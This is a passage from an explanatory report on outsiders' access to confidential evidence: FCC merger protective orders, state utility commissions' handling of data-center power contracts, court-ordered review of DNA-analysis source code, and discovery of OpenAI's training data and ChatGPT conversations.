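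But the objection is much stronger in light of the court's reason for valuing outside readers, which is that they may notice things the agency has overlooked. The agency can't explain in advance why it needs an outsider to read a clause whose importance it has missed. A strict necessity test therefore tends to give outsiders the evidence that officials already understand, and can keep them from the evidence where they would help most. The same problem can arise wherever access depends on need, as it does under Utah's test for data-center power contracts.

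The *Qwest* reasoning makes this worse. Whoever decides whether an average price can replace the contracts has to know what the average leaves out. Two distributors might pay the same price for a channel while one of them has a clause that keeps the channel off rival streaming services. An experienced programming lawyer would know to look for such a clause, but might never get to see the contracts.

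There is still a good argument for some test of need. Disney had not asked to merge with anyone, and the FCC had collected far more documents than usual. Without a test, the agency could demand a company's most valuable contracts from that company's customers and open them to anyone with a qualified lawyer. But the court's version was so strict that it blocked disclosure the court itself expected to do more good than harm.

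A compromise would be to let a few outside readers examine an index or a sample of the documents, and then argue for access to the rest. The FCC's older practice limited access in a somewhat similar way, because its staff chose a small set of documents before outsiders saw any. But staff will leave out documents whose importance they don't recognize, so it would be better to let the outside readers choose part of the sample.

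In July 2015 the FCC approved AT&T's purchase of DirecTV. Harold noted that the agency did not try again to justify opening the contracts before approving the deal.

### The FCC drops the necessity test

By then Charter had applied to buy Time Warner Cable, and the FCC's leaders wanted new confidentiality rules before they started the review. O'Rielly and another commissioner, Ajit Pai, objected in a joint statement released on July 30 and asked the agency to seek public comment first (FCC, 2015). The FCC adopted the rules anyway in September, by three votes to two.

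The fullest account is *Unprotected and Unpersuaded*, by O'Callaghan, a Duke law student. The FCC decided that the "persuasive showing" requirement applies only to public releases, and that showing files to people under a protective order is not a public release. It therefore no longer had to prove that the information was necessary. Any number of people could apply, and those approved could see everything confidential in the record, however sensitive. A company could still ask the FCC to keep a document from all outsiders, but the agency expected to agree only in extraordinary circumstances.

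In return, the FCC dropped the five-day rule and restored the programmers' right to appeal before disclosure, first to the full Commission and then to a court. Pai supported this part of the order.

O'Rielly opposed all of it, complaining that the agency could now demand documents it didn't need, call them relevant and show them to outsiders, according to Next TV's *FCC's O'Rielly Slams Protective Orders Item*. The majority answered that outside readers would give it a different perspective on the evidence. O'Rielly also thought protective orders were too weak for such sensitive material in so small an industry.

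O'Callaghan argued that the new policy was probably illegal. The FCC relied on a section of the Communications Act that lets it conduct proceedings in whatever way best serves justice and efficiency. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a law about an agency's internal housekeeping does not authorize the agency to release trade secrets. O'Callaghan considered the FCC's section a housekeeping law because it sits among provisions about quorums and annual reports. The FCC, however, relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that had applied the section to the disclosure of information. O'Callaghan also thought the FCC had changed its policy too much to skip public comment.

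The studios and networks raised similar objections when they asked the FCC to reconsider, according to Next TV's *Studios, Nets Ask FCC to Rethink Charter/TWC Protective Orders*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In the Matter of Applications of Charter Communications Inc., et al* (2015) describes the pro-business legal group's brief urging the agency to rescind the order.

### Access today

The FCC still works in much the same way, even though Pai later chaired it from 2017 to 2021. In January 2026 it issued a protective order for the merger of Nexstar and TEGNA, two owners of local television stations. The *Protective Order* (2026) contains no necessity test and justifies access with a passage about meaningful public participation. Ausick (2015) quoted the same passage from the 2015 order in *FCC Begins Countdown on Time Warner, Charter Merger*.

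Anyone who has filed a substantial comment on the merger, or honestly intends to, can send an outside lawyer or consultant to read the most sensitive files, which may include the contracts under which pay-TV companies carry local stations. A nonprofit can use its own staff lawyers and experts as long as they take no part in competitive decision-making, which is a big help to groups that can't afford a law firm.

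Readers must give the companies at least five business days' notice, and a company has three business days to object. If the Media Bureau rejects the objection, the company has ten business days to appeal to the Commission and another ten to ask a court to intervene if it loses there. The reader has to wait in the meantime. Approved readers can request copies of the files, though companies can limit copying of especially sensitive documents. The October 2014 orders did not allow readers to request copies of programming contracts. The lawyers can base their advice to clients on what they have read but can't reveal it. Anyone who breaks the rules may face a fine or a ban from practicing before the FCC.

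People who request confidential files without a protective order still have trouble showing that they need them. In December 2025 the FCC turned down Skywave Networks, which had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the redacted parts of other companies' applications for experimental radio licenses. Skywave said it needed them to assess a proposal to open shortwave frequencies to new uses. The FCC replied in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that a published 35-page engineering study gave Skywave enough information to comment.

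The Nexstar case also shows that access under the current rules can come late. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), opponents including DirecTV, EchoStar and several public interest groups filed their formal petitions against the merger on December 31, 2025, but the FCC did not issue the protective order until January 13. The opponents therefore had to write their main case before they could use the order to read the confidential evidence. They could still submit further arguments, and DirecTV proposed conditions on the merger in March. The Media Bureau approved the merger on March 19.

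## Data-center power contracts before state utility commissions

Some groups that question power contracts for data centers never get to read the confidential evidence, unlike opponents of the Nexstar merger, who got to read the evidence in their case late. A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and its operator often negotiates the contract with the local utility in private. State regulators then have to decide whether the deal will raise other customers' bills and whether anyone outside government may check the figures.

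### How a commission sets rates

Many American households can buy electricity from only one utility, and a state commission limits what that utility can charge. The commission adds up the utility's reasonable costs for a year, such as fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation, and then allows a return on the money invested in power plants and lines. Regulators call that invested money the rate base.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $600 million and a rate base of $2 billion. If the commission allows a 7 percent return on its rate base, the utility can collect $740 million. The commission then divides this sum among households, businesses and factories, roughly according to the costs each group causes, and sets their prices. People argue about every step. A utility earns more by building more, so it may want a plant that its customers don't need, and each group of customers wants another group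 to pay for it.

Any of these customers can ask to intervene. Intervenors can demand documents from the utility, file testimony from their own experts and question the utility's witnesses at a hearing. The Montana Public Service Commission (2026) described one such case step by step in a report to state legislators. NorthWestern Energy, Montana's largest utility, asked in July 2024 to raise its electricity rates by $69.4 million, partly to pay for a new gas-fired plant in Yellowstone County. The intervenors included the state's consumer advocate, Walmart, federal agencies, the Northern Cheyenne Tribe and environmental groups.

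In January 2025 they filed testimony that disputed, among other things, whether NorthWestern had invested prudently in the plant, how much profit it should earn and how to divide the costs among customers. NorthWestern answered in March and settled many of the issues with several intervenors that spring. The commission held a hearing in June and issued its final order on December 24, 17 months after the application.

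### What a data center can do to other people's bills

A new data center can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for the existing grid, but it can also raise them. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a plant for one data center and plans to recover the money over 30 years, but the data center signs a 15-year contract and closes after five. An exit fee in the contract might cover the remaining cost. If it doesn't, the utility will probably ask its other customers to pay the rest. The contract's length, minimum payments and collateral therefore matter a great deal to those customers, but utilities often want to keep such terms secret.

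The risk is greater where data centers would use much more power than existing customers. NorthWestern has signed letters of intent to supply up to 1,400 megawatts to three developers, while its current customers use about 759 megawatts on average, according to Earthjustice's *Complaint* (2025). Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents several intervenors in Montana.

In April 2026 Public Service Company of Colorado, a subsidiary of Xcel Energy, proposed standard terms for new customers that need 50 megawatts or more. Three state offices joined the case by right, and 18 other companies, cities and groups asked to join. Those 18 had to show that the outcome could substantially affect their interests and that nobody else would adequately represent them.

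The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) sets out the intervenors' reasons for joining the case. A nonprofit that helps poor households with energy bills feared that those households would pay for data centers, and a mining company had the same worry about its own bill. Environmental groups also cared about what kinds of power plant would serve the new customers. Google wanted a say in the terms on which it would buy power. Black Hills, another Colorado utility, worried about its own chances of attracting large customers. The commission admitted everyone, so some intervenors could profit from information about the others.

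### Utah's "regulator access only" tier

In January 2026 Rocky Mountain Power, Utah's main electric utility, signed a contract to supply more than 100 megawatts to a single customer. The Utah Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Settlement and Denying Motion for Access to Materials* (2026) leaves out the customer's name and line of business, but a data center of that size would go through the same process. State law requires the commission to approve such a contract if it complies with the statute and the large customer, rather than existing customers, pays the added costs of its service. The commission must decide within 60 days of the application and may not review the contract's other terms.

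Utah's rules for these contracts add a third tier above the usual "confidential" and "highly confidential". A utility can mark information "regulator access only", which limits it to three state bodies: the commission, the Division of Public Utilities and the Office of Consumer Services, which represents households and small businesses. Other people who can read highly confidential files can't see it.

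An intervenor can challenge the marking and propose another safeguard, such as an NDA. If the proposal is reasonable, the utility has to show that someone could use the information to its competitive disadvantage. But the rules presume that pricing terms, credit terms and the terms for carrying them out are commercially sensitive and belong in the restricted tier. An intervenor can rebut this presumption, but has to do so without having read the terms.

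The commission admitted the Utah Association of Energy Users, a group of large power users, to the case on March 3. A week later, with the hearing due on March 17, the association asked for its lawyer and its expert witness to see the restricted material. It wanted to check whether the accounting would keep other customers from subsidizing the contract, though it did not accuse Rocky Mountain Power of trying to make them do so.

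It was reasonable to want to check this. On March 13 the utility had reached a settlement with the Division and the Office. Under the settlement, the utility takes the market value of the electricity the large customer uses each hour and subtracts it from the power costs shared among its customers. If the large customer uses 100 megawatt-hours when the market price is $40 per megawatt-hour, the utility subtracts $4,000. If supplying that power added $4,500 to the shared costs, other customers would pay the remaining $500. The settlement also keeps the cost of new resources for the large customer out of other customers' rates unless the commission approves a change in a separate proceeding.

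Rocky Mountain Power objected that outsiders could combine the restricted terms with other information to work out sensitive prices. It also argued that it competes for large customers and that an NDA would not protect it well enough in this case. The commission found that the terms qualified for the presumption and that the association had not shown a "clear and convincing need" to see them. It denied the motion in March and explained its reasons on April 10, just before the 60 days ran out.

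The association's timing counted heavily against it. The commission could not postpone the hearing without missing its legal deadline, so it considered the motion moot as a practical matter. But the timetable left little room for any intervenor to file earlier, and the association had become a party only two weeks before the hearing. The commission stated that its denial sets no precedent, and it suggested that an intervenor who files early could get a closed hearing on particular redactions.

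The rule that puts the burden on the utility helped the association little once the presumption applied. Like the necessity standard in *CBS v. FCC*, a test of clear and convincing need requires people to prove the value of evidence they haven't seen. The Office of Consumer Services, which represented small customers, could read everything and signed the settlement. It took no position on whether the association should also have access. Large businesses had no representative with that access, although they too could end up paying if the accounting failed.

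### Colorado opens the load forecasts

Two months later, on June 15, Colorado's commission rejected a similar restriction. Xcel's subsidiary had asked for special protection for 16 categories of data. It would have let a reasonable number of each party's lawyers and experts read the first 11 under an NDA. Those included fuel costs, power-plant outages and hourly market prices. The subsidiary also wanted to keep its cost estimates for transmission projects from companies that might bid for the work.

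The dispute was about two other categories of information, which the utility wanted only the commission, its staff and the state's consumer advocate to see. One was information about individual customers, including their locations and forecasts of their power needs. The other was anything the utility had promised to keep confidential under an NDA or similar agreement.

Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, accepted that the customer data were highly confidential but wanted to read them under an NDA. It argued that the power lines serving the Denver area are already short of capacity, so a data center there could have very different costs from one elsewhere, and outsiders can't estimate those costs without knowing its location. The group also pointed out that the utility had let it read similar contractually protected material in another recent case.

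Google supported the utility. It argued that the data-center market is extremely competitive and that an accidental release of load forecasts, locations or contracts could expose companies' plans in Colorado and other states. It worried about the people it negotiates with as well as its rivals, and said that such people wanted to take part in the case.

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission mostly agreed with the environmental group. It found that the utility had not shown that the usual NDAs were inadequate, and it considered load forecasts and locations necessary for evaluating the main issues. Intervenors who don't compete with the customers or the utility can read the forecasts and locations after signing an NDA, although the utility may withhold information that identifies the customers. A reasonable number of lawyers and experts can also read the material protected by contract. The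 commission approves the form of these NDAs and orders the utility to accept them, so they resemble a protective order more than a contract that a firm can refuse to sign.

Withholding customers' names may not conceal their identities, because someone who knows that a customer will need 300 megawatts at a particular site can often guess who it is from land sales and local news. The NDA therefore has to provide most of the protection. It is also unclear who counts as a competitor. Google belongs to Colorado Energy Consumers, an association of large businesses that intervened separately, and the association's lawyers might want data that Google should not see. The commission left further disputes about access to an administrative law judge.

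Utah and Colorado were deciding slightly different questions. The Utah association wanted prices and credit terms, which a rival could use in its next negotiation, while much of the Colorado dispute was about loads and locations. But the contractually protected material that Colorado opened could include prices too, so the type of data doesn't fully explain the different outcomes. Utah's rules presumptively placed pricing terms in the restricted tier, whereas Colorado's commission started from its ordinary NDAs and asked the utility why they weren't enough.

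Colorado also had more time. Its commission was setting standard terms for many customers and wanted the hearing to end by late October, more than six months after the utility filed. Even a sympathetic Utah commission would have struggled to order disclosure, let an expert study the contract and hear the expert's testimony within a week. States that want quick approvals could require the utility to file a proposed NDA with its application, so that outside experts can start reading the contract almost immediately.

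### Montana's fight over the burden of proof

Montana's dispute is about how much a utility must prove before regulators withhold its documents from the public. In September 2025 the state's commission asked NorthWestern for its letters of intent with the data-center developers Atlas, Sabey and Quantica. NorthWestern said it would supply the letters under a protective order because they contained trade secrets. In a supporting sworn statement, an executive wrote that disclosure would violate nondisclosure agreements and "could put the parties at a competitive disadvantage".

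The commission issued Protective Order 8040 on December 2, finding that NorthWestern had kept the terms secret and that this secrecy helped the company negotiate reasonable terms with each customer. NorthWestern then filed heavily redacted letters. It blacked out even the clauses on which state's law would apply, along with the amount of power Quantica would need and the start date for Sabey's service. But it had already told investors that Quantica would need 175 megawatts from 2028, rising to 500 by 2030, and that Sabey's service would begin in mid-2027.

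Seven groups challenged the order in March 2026. Earthjustice's *Motion Challenging Protective Order 8040 and Supporting Memorandum* argues that the commission wrongly left the public to disprove NorthWestern's confidentiality claim. Montana law presumes that people can read what a utility files with the commission. Under the commission's rules, a utility that wants to keep information secret must describe it, item by item or by category, in terms the public can discuss. It must also provide sworn facts and prove that the secrecy gives it economic value or a competitive advantage.

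According to the groups, NorthWestern never described what was in the letters, so nobody could properly contest its claim. They contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Ronan Telephone Company named its competitors and explained that a rival who saw its data would know exactly what rates to offer to lure away each customer. The groups also argued that an NDA can't prove that something is a trade secret. If it could, any two companies could hide a document from the public just by agreeing to.

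The state constitution gives Montanans a right to examine documents held by public bodies. In a 2003 case involving the *Great Falls Tribune*, the Montana Supreme Court ruled that the commission can't accept a utility's bare assertion of confidentiality, because doing so unconstitutionally shifts the initial burden of proof to the public. Earthjustice argues that the commission repeated this mistake and also failed to weigh NorthWestern's need for secrecy against the benefits of disclosure.

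NorthWestern argues that a data center's potential size is different from the specific terms in its letter. That is a good reason to redact a price, which would be useful to the next developer, but not a start date that investors already have. The groups want the commission to release the complete letters, which could go too far if some of the terms would help a rival. An item-by-item description, as the rules call for, would let the commission separate those terms from the ones it can release.

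The order includes a standard NDA for people who want access to the protected information, but the groups want it published. Lundquist's *Energy watchdogs* reports that they have to ask the commission before they can go to court. The commission does not appear to have ruled on their motion.

The argument has since continued in other cases. State law bars NorthWestern from supplying a customer whose average load is 5 megawatts or more until the commission finds that doing so won't harm other customers over the long term. On March 31, NorthWestern proposed standard terms under which the commission would review individual contracts only for loads of at least 50 megawatts. The utility said requirements such as minimum bills and collateral would protect existing customers, according to Szpaller's *NorthWestern Energy files data center tariff proposal*.

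The groups joined that case too. In July, Earthjustice's *Intervenors' Motion to Clarify the Scope and Brief in Support* asked the commission to consider a separate rate class for data centers and warned that contracts below 50 megawatts would escape review. According to Earthjustice's *Groups Seek Intervention in NorthWestern Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*, the groups' November 2025 complaint asking for an investigation of the data-center plans was still pending in June.

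Critics also complained that NorthWestern's 20-year power plan disclosed too little about its data-center agreements (Szpaller, *NW Energy's resource plan criticized for ignoring data centers*). In August the commission called the plan deficient and gave the utility 30 days to revise it (Murphy, 2026, *Utility regulators give NorthWestern 30 days to revise 'deficient' power plan*).

The commission also voted 3–2 to approve NorthWestern's merger with Black Hills Corp., after closing part of its meeting to the public. Two intervenors asked a court to void the approval, arguing that the closed session violated their constitutional right to know (Szpaller, *Merger of NorthWestern Energy, Black Hills lands in court*). The merged company is now called Bright Horizon Energy.

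### Michigan approves a deal without intervenors

On December 18, 2025, Michigan's commission approved contracts for DTE Energy to supply 1.4 gigawatts to a single data center in Saline Township. That is as much power as the three Montana developers together might take. Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building the data center for OpenAI.

The commission decided DTE's request *ex parte*, without a contested case in which intervenors could have demanded documents from DTE and filed testimony. State Attorney General Dana Nessel and a coalition of environmental and consumer groups had pressed for a contested case. The public got heavily redacted copies of the contracts, according to Davidson, a reporter for the *Michigan Advance*.

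The commission's staff had read the unredacted contracts, and the commission's spokesman called the conditions it imposed the strongest consumer protections for a data-center power contract in the country. The conditions required DTE to update its standard terms for large customers and to compare the resources it would need to meet the state's clean-energy target with and without the data center. The staff may well have negotiated a good deal for customers, but people who can read only the redacted contracts have no good way to tell.

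By January 2026 Nessel and the coalition had each petitioned for a rehearing. Nessel disputed the commission's authority to approve the contracts without a contested case and questioned how the conditions would stop DTE from passing on the data center's costs. The coalition asked how the commission would enforce the conditions. DTE maintained that the contracts protect its other customers from subsidizing the data center.

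Utah's association lost its motion, but it could argue for access at a hearing and got a written explanation of the refusal. Michigan's commission skipped the contested case, so outsiders got neither the confidential terms nor a proceeding in which to ask for them.

### Do intervenors change the outcome?

A Utah case allows a small comparison of intervenors with and without access to a contract. The two state bodies that could read it negotiated extra accounting protections for other customers. The association, which had no access, did not oppose the result but told the commission it still had questions about whether the accounting would work.

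NorthWestern's rate case also suggests that intervenors can influence a commission's decision. Intervenors challenged the utility's investment in the Yellowstone plant, and the commission allowed about $246 million for the plant in the rate base, roughly $42 million less than the utility wanted. The commission might have made the same cut without them. At an assumed return of 7 percent, the reduction would save customers about $3 million a year, before counting depreciation.

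The settlement probably helped customers too. In May 2025 NorthWestern began charging the electricity rates it had requested, which added $8.13 a month to the bill of a household using 750 kilowatt-hours, compared with July 2024. In June it switched to the lower rates in its April settlement with several intervenors, and the increase fell to $4.62. Some of the drop may be due to the Yellowstone plant, which the settlement left for the commission to decide. The final increase was larger. The Montana Environmental Information Center (2026), one of the intervenors, estimated that residential bills would be about 12 percent higher from February 2026 than in July 2024.

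Studies covering many rate cases have found similar results. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014), in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower returns in states with an official consumer advocate. But states that create such an office may already have tougher regulators, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the advocate caused. Littlechild (2009) found that Florida's consumer advocate had negotiated settlements with large rate reductions, often in exchange for giving utilities more flexibility in their accounting. These studies concern the effect of having an advocate and don't measure how much of that effect depends on reading confidential documents.

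To understand a power contract, a community group also needs a lawyer and an economist who know utility accounts, and few groups can pay for both. California's intervenor compensation program lets a group that would otherwise face significant financial hardship recover its reasonable legal and expert costs if it made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision. The utility pays the award and recovers it from customers. A $200,000 award split equally among five million customers would cost each of them four cents.

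The group has to find the money in the meantime and may never get it back if the commission ignores its arguments. Michigan instead makes grants to nonprofits from a fund that utilities pay into, so a group can have the money before it hires an expert.

California's approach works less well when the main evidence is secret. An expert who can't see the price terms is unlikely to change a commission's mind about them, so a group that is denied access may also lose its chance of being paid. Neither kind of funding helps much when a commission approves a contract without opening a case that outside groups can join.

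## Court-ordered inspection of DNA software and OpenAI's data

A group that wants to read a utility's power contract needs a commission to open a case and admit the group to it. People in a lawsuit or a criminal trial are already parties, so the rules of discovery let them demand evidence from the other side and sometimes from companies outside the case. American judges have used these rules to let outsiders examine the code of programs that link suspects to DNA. More recently, they have let outsiders examine the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and millions of ChatGPT users' conversations.

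### How discovery works

Besides demanding documents, each side in a federal civil suit can send the other written questions and question witnesses under oath before the trial. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the request must be proportionate, which a judge decides by comparing the evidence's likely value with the cost of producing it. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in *CBS v. FCC*, where the evidence had to be absolutely needed. If a company disobeys an order to produce evidence, the judge may fine it or bar it from using related evidence of its own.

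Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt from discovery. Once the owner has shown good cause for secrecy, the party seeking the information usually has to show why it needs the information, and the judge considers whether a protective order would sufficiently reduce the harm from disclosure. If a soft-drink maker accuses a rival of stealing its recipe, someone has to compare the two recipes, but the judge can have outside chemists do it.

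Discovery in criminal cases varies by state and is often narrower. But defendants have a constitutional right to present a complete defense, and this right can conflict with trade secrecy when the prosecution relies on a program whose maker won't reveal the code.

### New York City's DNA program

Police found two guns in the Bronx apartment of Kevin Johnson's ex-girlfriend, where he sometimes stayed. Both guns carried a mixture of several people's DNA. The city's medical examiner's office analyzed the mixtures with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program it had developed.

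FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture with how probable they would be if an unrelated person had. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Johnson's ratio was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

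Such a number is hard to verify. A lab can check a breathalyzer against a blood test, but no measurement gives the true likelihood ratio of a DNA mixture. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the statistical model and the code that implements it.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the medical examiner's office had refused for years to show defense experts the code, even under a protective order. The state's expert panel on DNA methods had recommended FST in 2010 without access to the code, according to ProPublica. In July 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, became the first to make the office hand over the code. She ruled that it was relevant at least to a hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. But her protective order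 barred Johnson's lawyers and experts from sharing the code or discussing it with anyone else.

Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics consulting firm, reviewed the code for the defense. He and other defense experts found that FST sometimes discarded evidence without notifying users. The program compared DNA at 15 locations, calculated a ratio for each and multiplied the ratios. It also added up the population frequencies of the DNA variants observed at each location. If the sum reached 97 percent in any of four reference groups, FST left that location out of the calculation.

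Dropping a location could change which side the evidence favored. Suppose 14 locations give a combined ratio of 4, which slightly favors the prosecution, and the last one gives 0.2. The full result is 0.8, which slightly favors the suspect, but if the program drops the last location, it reports 4.

Adams wrote in an affidavit that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned". The medical examiner's office replied that the criticisms were about style rather than substance and that FST's calculations were reliable. The public could not judge between them, because the available copies of the affidavits were heavily redacted.

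The office later said that the day after FST went into use in 2011, its staff noticed that the program had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. It said a programmer had accidentally deleted a few words of code. The office restored them and added the 97 percent rule as a safeguard, according to Chun (2023), the New York judge who wrote *People v Burrus*. It then rechecked some of its original test samples and ran 1,246 profiles of people who had not contributed to them. But it did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST. An official explained in 2017 that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

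The city had used FST in about 1,350 cases by then. Christopher Flood, one of Johnson's lawyers, told Caproni that Adams's critique affected every result the program had produced. But Flood and Adams couldn't explain the critique to the lawyers in those other cases without breaking the order. Johnson pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession and got 28 months in prison, so no jury weighed the finding in his case either.

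ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, filed a public-records request for the code in July 2017, and the medical examiner's office refused it. In September, with free help from a Yale law clinic, ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order. The city did not oppose this, and its lawyer had complained that the redactions were making misunderstandings of the code worse. Caproni released the code and the unredacted affidavits in October, about 15 months after her original ruling.

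### What publication revealed about the program

After ProPublica posted the code online, anyone could measure how much the hidden rule mattered. Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, ran FST with the rule switched on and off, using the city's own test set of 439 mixtures with known contributors. They found that the rule affected 104 of the mixtures.

They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to any of them, making 28,000 comparisons. In five comparisons, the rule caused FST to wrongly implicate someone when it would otherwise have pointed away from them. The rule also corrected some errors, so the program made 23 false matches both with and without it, though they were not all the same matches.

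That is a small effect, but it would matter a great deal to a defendant on trial because of one of the five. The study also did not test mixtures from real cases, which may be messier than samples made in a laboratory.

In *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020), the forensic scientists Buckleton and Curran replied to the critics that nobody had hidden the rule, since comments in the code explained it, and that it did not consistently hurt defendants. But the comments were of little use to defense lawyers who had no access to the code. Both scientists later testified for the prosecution in the Burrus murder case. The prosecution's experts persuaded Chun, who ruled in 2023 that FST was generally accepted among scientists. A New Jersey appeals court had found otherwise in *Rochat*, and he disagreed with it.

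The experts still disagree, but they can now argue about measured error rates. Earlier, under the protective order, the public had a redacted warning from one side and a denial from the other.

### The fight over TrueAllele

Lawyers in New Jersey used the FST findings to get access to another DNA program. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. The state sent its data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver.

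No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the state had to show that scientists generally considered it reliable. The state called Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, as its witness. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code, the records of bugs and changes, and other development documents. Adams was the defense expert in this case too.

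TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin argued that the defense didn't need any of it, and estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years (17,000 hours of work) to finish. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code, but the defense rejected its terms. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, set out both sides' proposals in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

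| | Cybergenetics's first offer | Defense's proposed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers | One defense expert with no interest in competing products | Experts with no commercial or employment interest in competing products, and others who accept the order |
| Computer | Isolated, with no storage devices allowed | Isolated, with any software needed for the review |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and handed to the company | Notes, plus extracts and screenshots of relevant code for the expert's report |
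| Penalty | Automatic $1 million for a breach | Civil and criminal sanctions for a willful breach |

The company's terms also required one of its representatives to supervise the expert while video cameras recorded the inspection. Adams objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult biologists and statisticians while he did so. He doubted that any expert would accept all the liability for a breach. The state later dropped the demand for the expert's notes and offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office. It still insisted that notes be handwritten and that the $1 million be due even for a negligent breach. It also wanted the defense to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

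The trial judge refused the defense's request in June 2020, saying the expert was welcome to come and take notes. In February 2021 the Appellate Division reversed that decision and held that a defendant can see the code of a novel DNA program under a protective order after showing a "particularized need" for it. Judges should consider how specific the request is, how well a protective order could protect the company, and whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support. They can also consider anything unusual about the case.

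Pickett's lawyers hadn't seen TrueAllele's code, so they argued that they needed access by pointing to similar programs. They cited FST and also STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, in which an error had affected 60 criminal cases and forced analysts to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. In an earlier case, New Jersey's Supreme Court had ordered a breathalyzer company to open its code, and reviewers had found errors there too. This evidence gave the court good reason to think that a review of TrueAllele might find a fault, though it didn't prove that there was one. The FST evidence would have been much harder to use if Caproni's order had still been in force.

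The state relied on 36 studies in which Cybergenetics, crime labs or both had tested TrueAllele on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. The court objected mainly that none of the studies checked whether the code correctly carried out its intended method. Eighteen other courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the judges gave those rulings little weight because they had depended largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies.

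Perlin had estimated that the code would take more than eight years to read. The court reasoned that, if so, an expert couldn't properly review it by sitting in a supervised room and copying lines out by hand. It also found no other case with such a rigid financial penalty, and noted that a model order for patent cases in Northern California lets reviewers print portions of source code. It left the trial judge to write the exact terms.

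Testing can also find mistakes. The state pointed out that testing had uncovered the STRmix errors, and the court accepted this. Elson, the assistant prosecutor, asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that testing had revealed FST's problems too. That is partly right, since the New York lab noticed the impossible negative ratio while using the program. But defense experts found the lab's undisclosed fix by reading the code. An outsider who could only run FST would have had trouble working out why some evidence had no effect on the answer.

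Cybergenetics resisted more firmly in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal gun case in Pennsylvania. It told the government it was not willing to disclose the code, although it supplied a proposed protective order, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum Order* (2021). A software company isn't on trial and may care more about its code than about one conviction. But it still has a reason to disclose, because prosecutors are its customers and, under the Pickett ruling, could lose their DNA evidence if they can't produce the code.

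### Reading OpenAI's training data

Authors and publishers have sued OpenAI for using their work without permission to train its models. They needed to find out which books and articles OpenAI had copied. OpenAI had never let outsiders view its training data, according to Futurism, but in September 2024 it agreed to let a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates see it.

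The authors' lawyers and experts had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, and sign a visitors' log and an NDA. The data were on a secured computer with no internet or network connection. Readers could take notes by hand or on a separate computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy training data into their notes (Advanced Television, *OpenAI has to open training data*, 2024). A federal magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, then adopted the agreement as an order (Law360, *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024). In the separate suit by the *New York Times*, the court allowed discovery into ChatGPT's source code, again only in a secure room cut off from the internet (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025).

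These terms resemble the ones that the New Jersey court found too strict, but the inspections had different purposes. An author's expert mainly needs to establish that particular books are in the data, and can write down the titles, whereas Adams had to understand how thousands of lines of code worked together. A locked room therefore hinders a search for a known item much less than a search for an unknown fault.

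### The 20 million conversations

The *Times* and other news organizations also wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users. They first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted. But in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

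Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered the disclosure of personal information on such a scale (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI added that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 related ones.

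Wang thought the other conversations mattered because OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. A conversation in which ChatGPT summarizes the day's news may help answer that question even if it copies nothing from the *Times*.

She also considered the users' privacy. OpenAI would first de-identify the conversations by removing names and other identifying details, and the protective order would limit who could read them and for what purpose. The order is still needed after de-identification because someone who describes an unusual illness and a small employer may be recognizable without a name.

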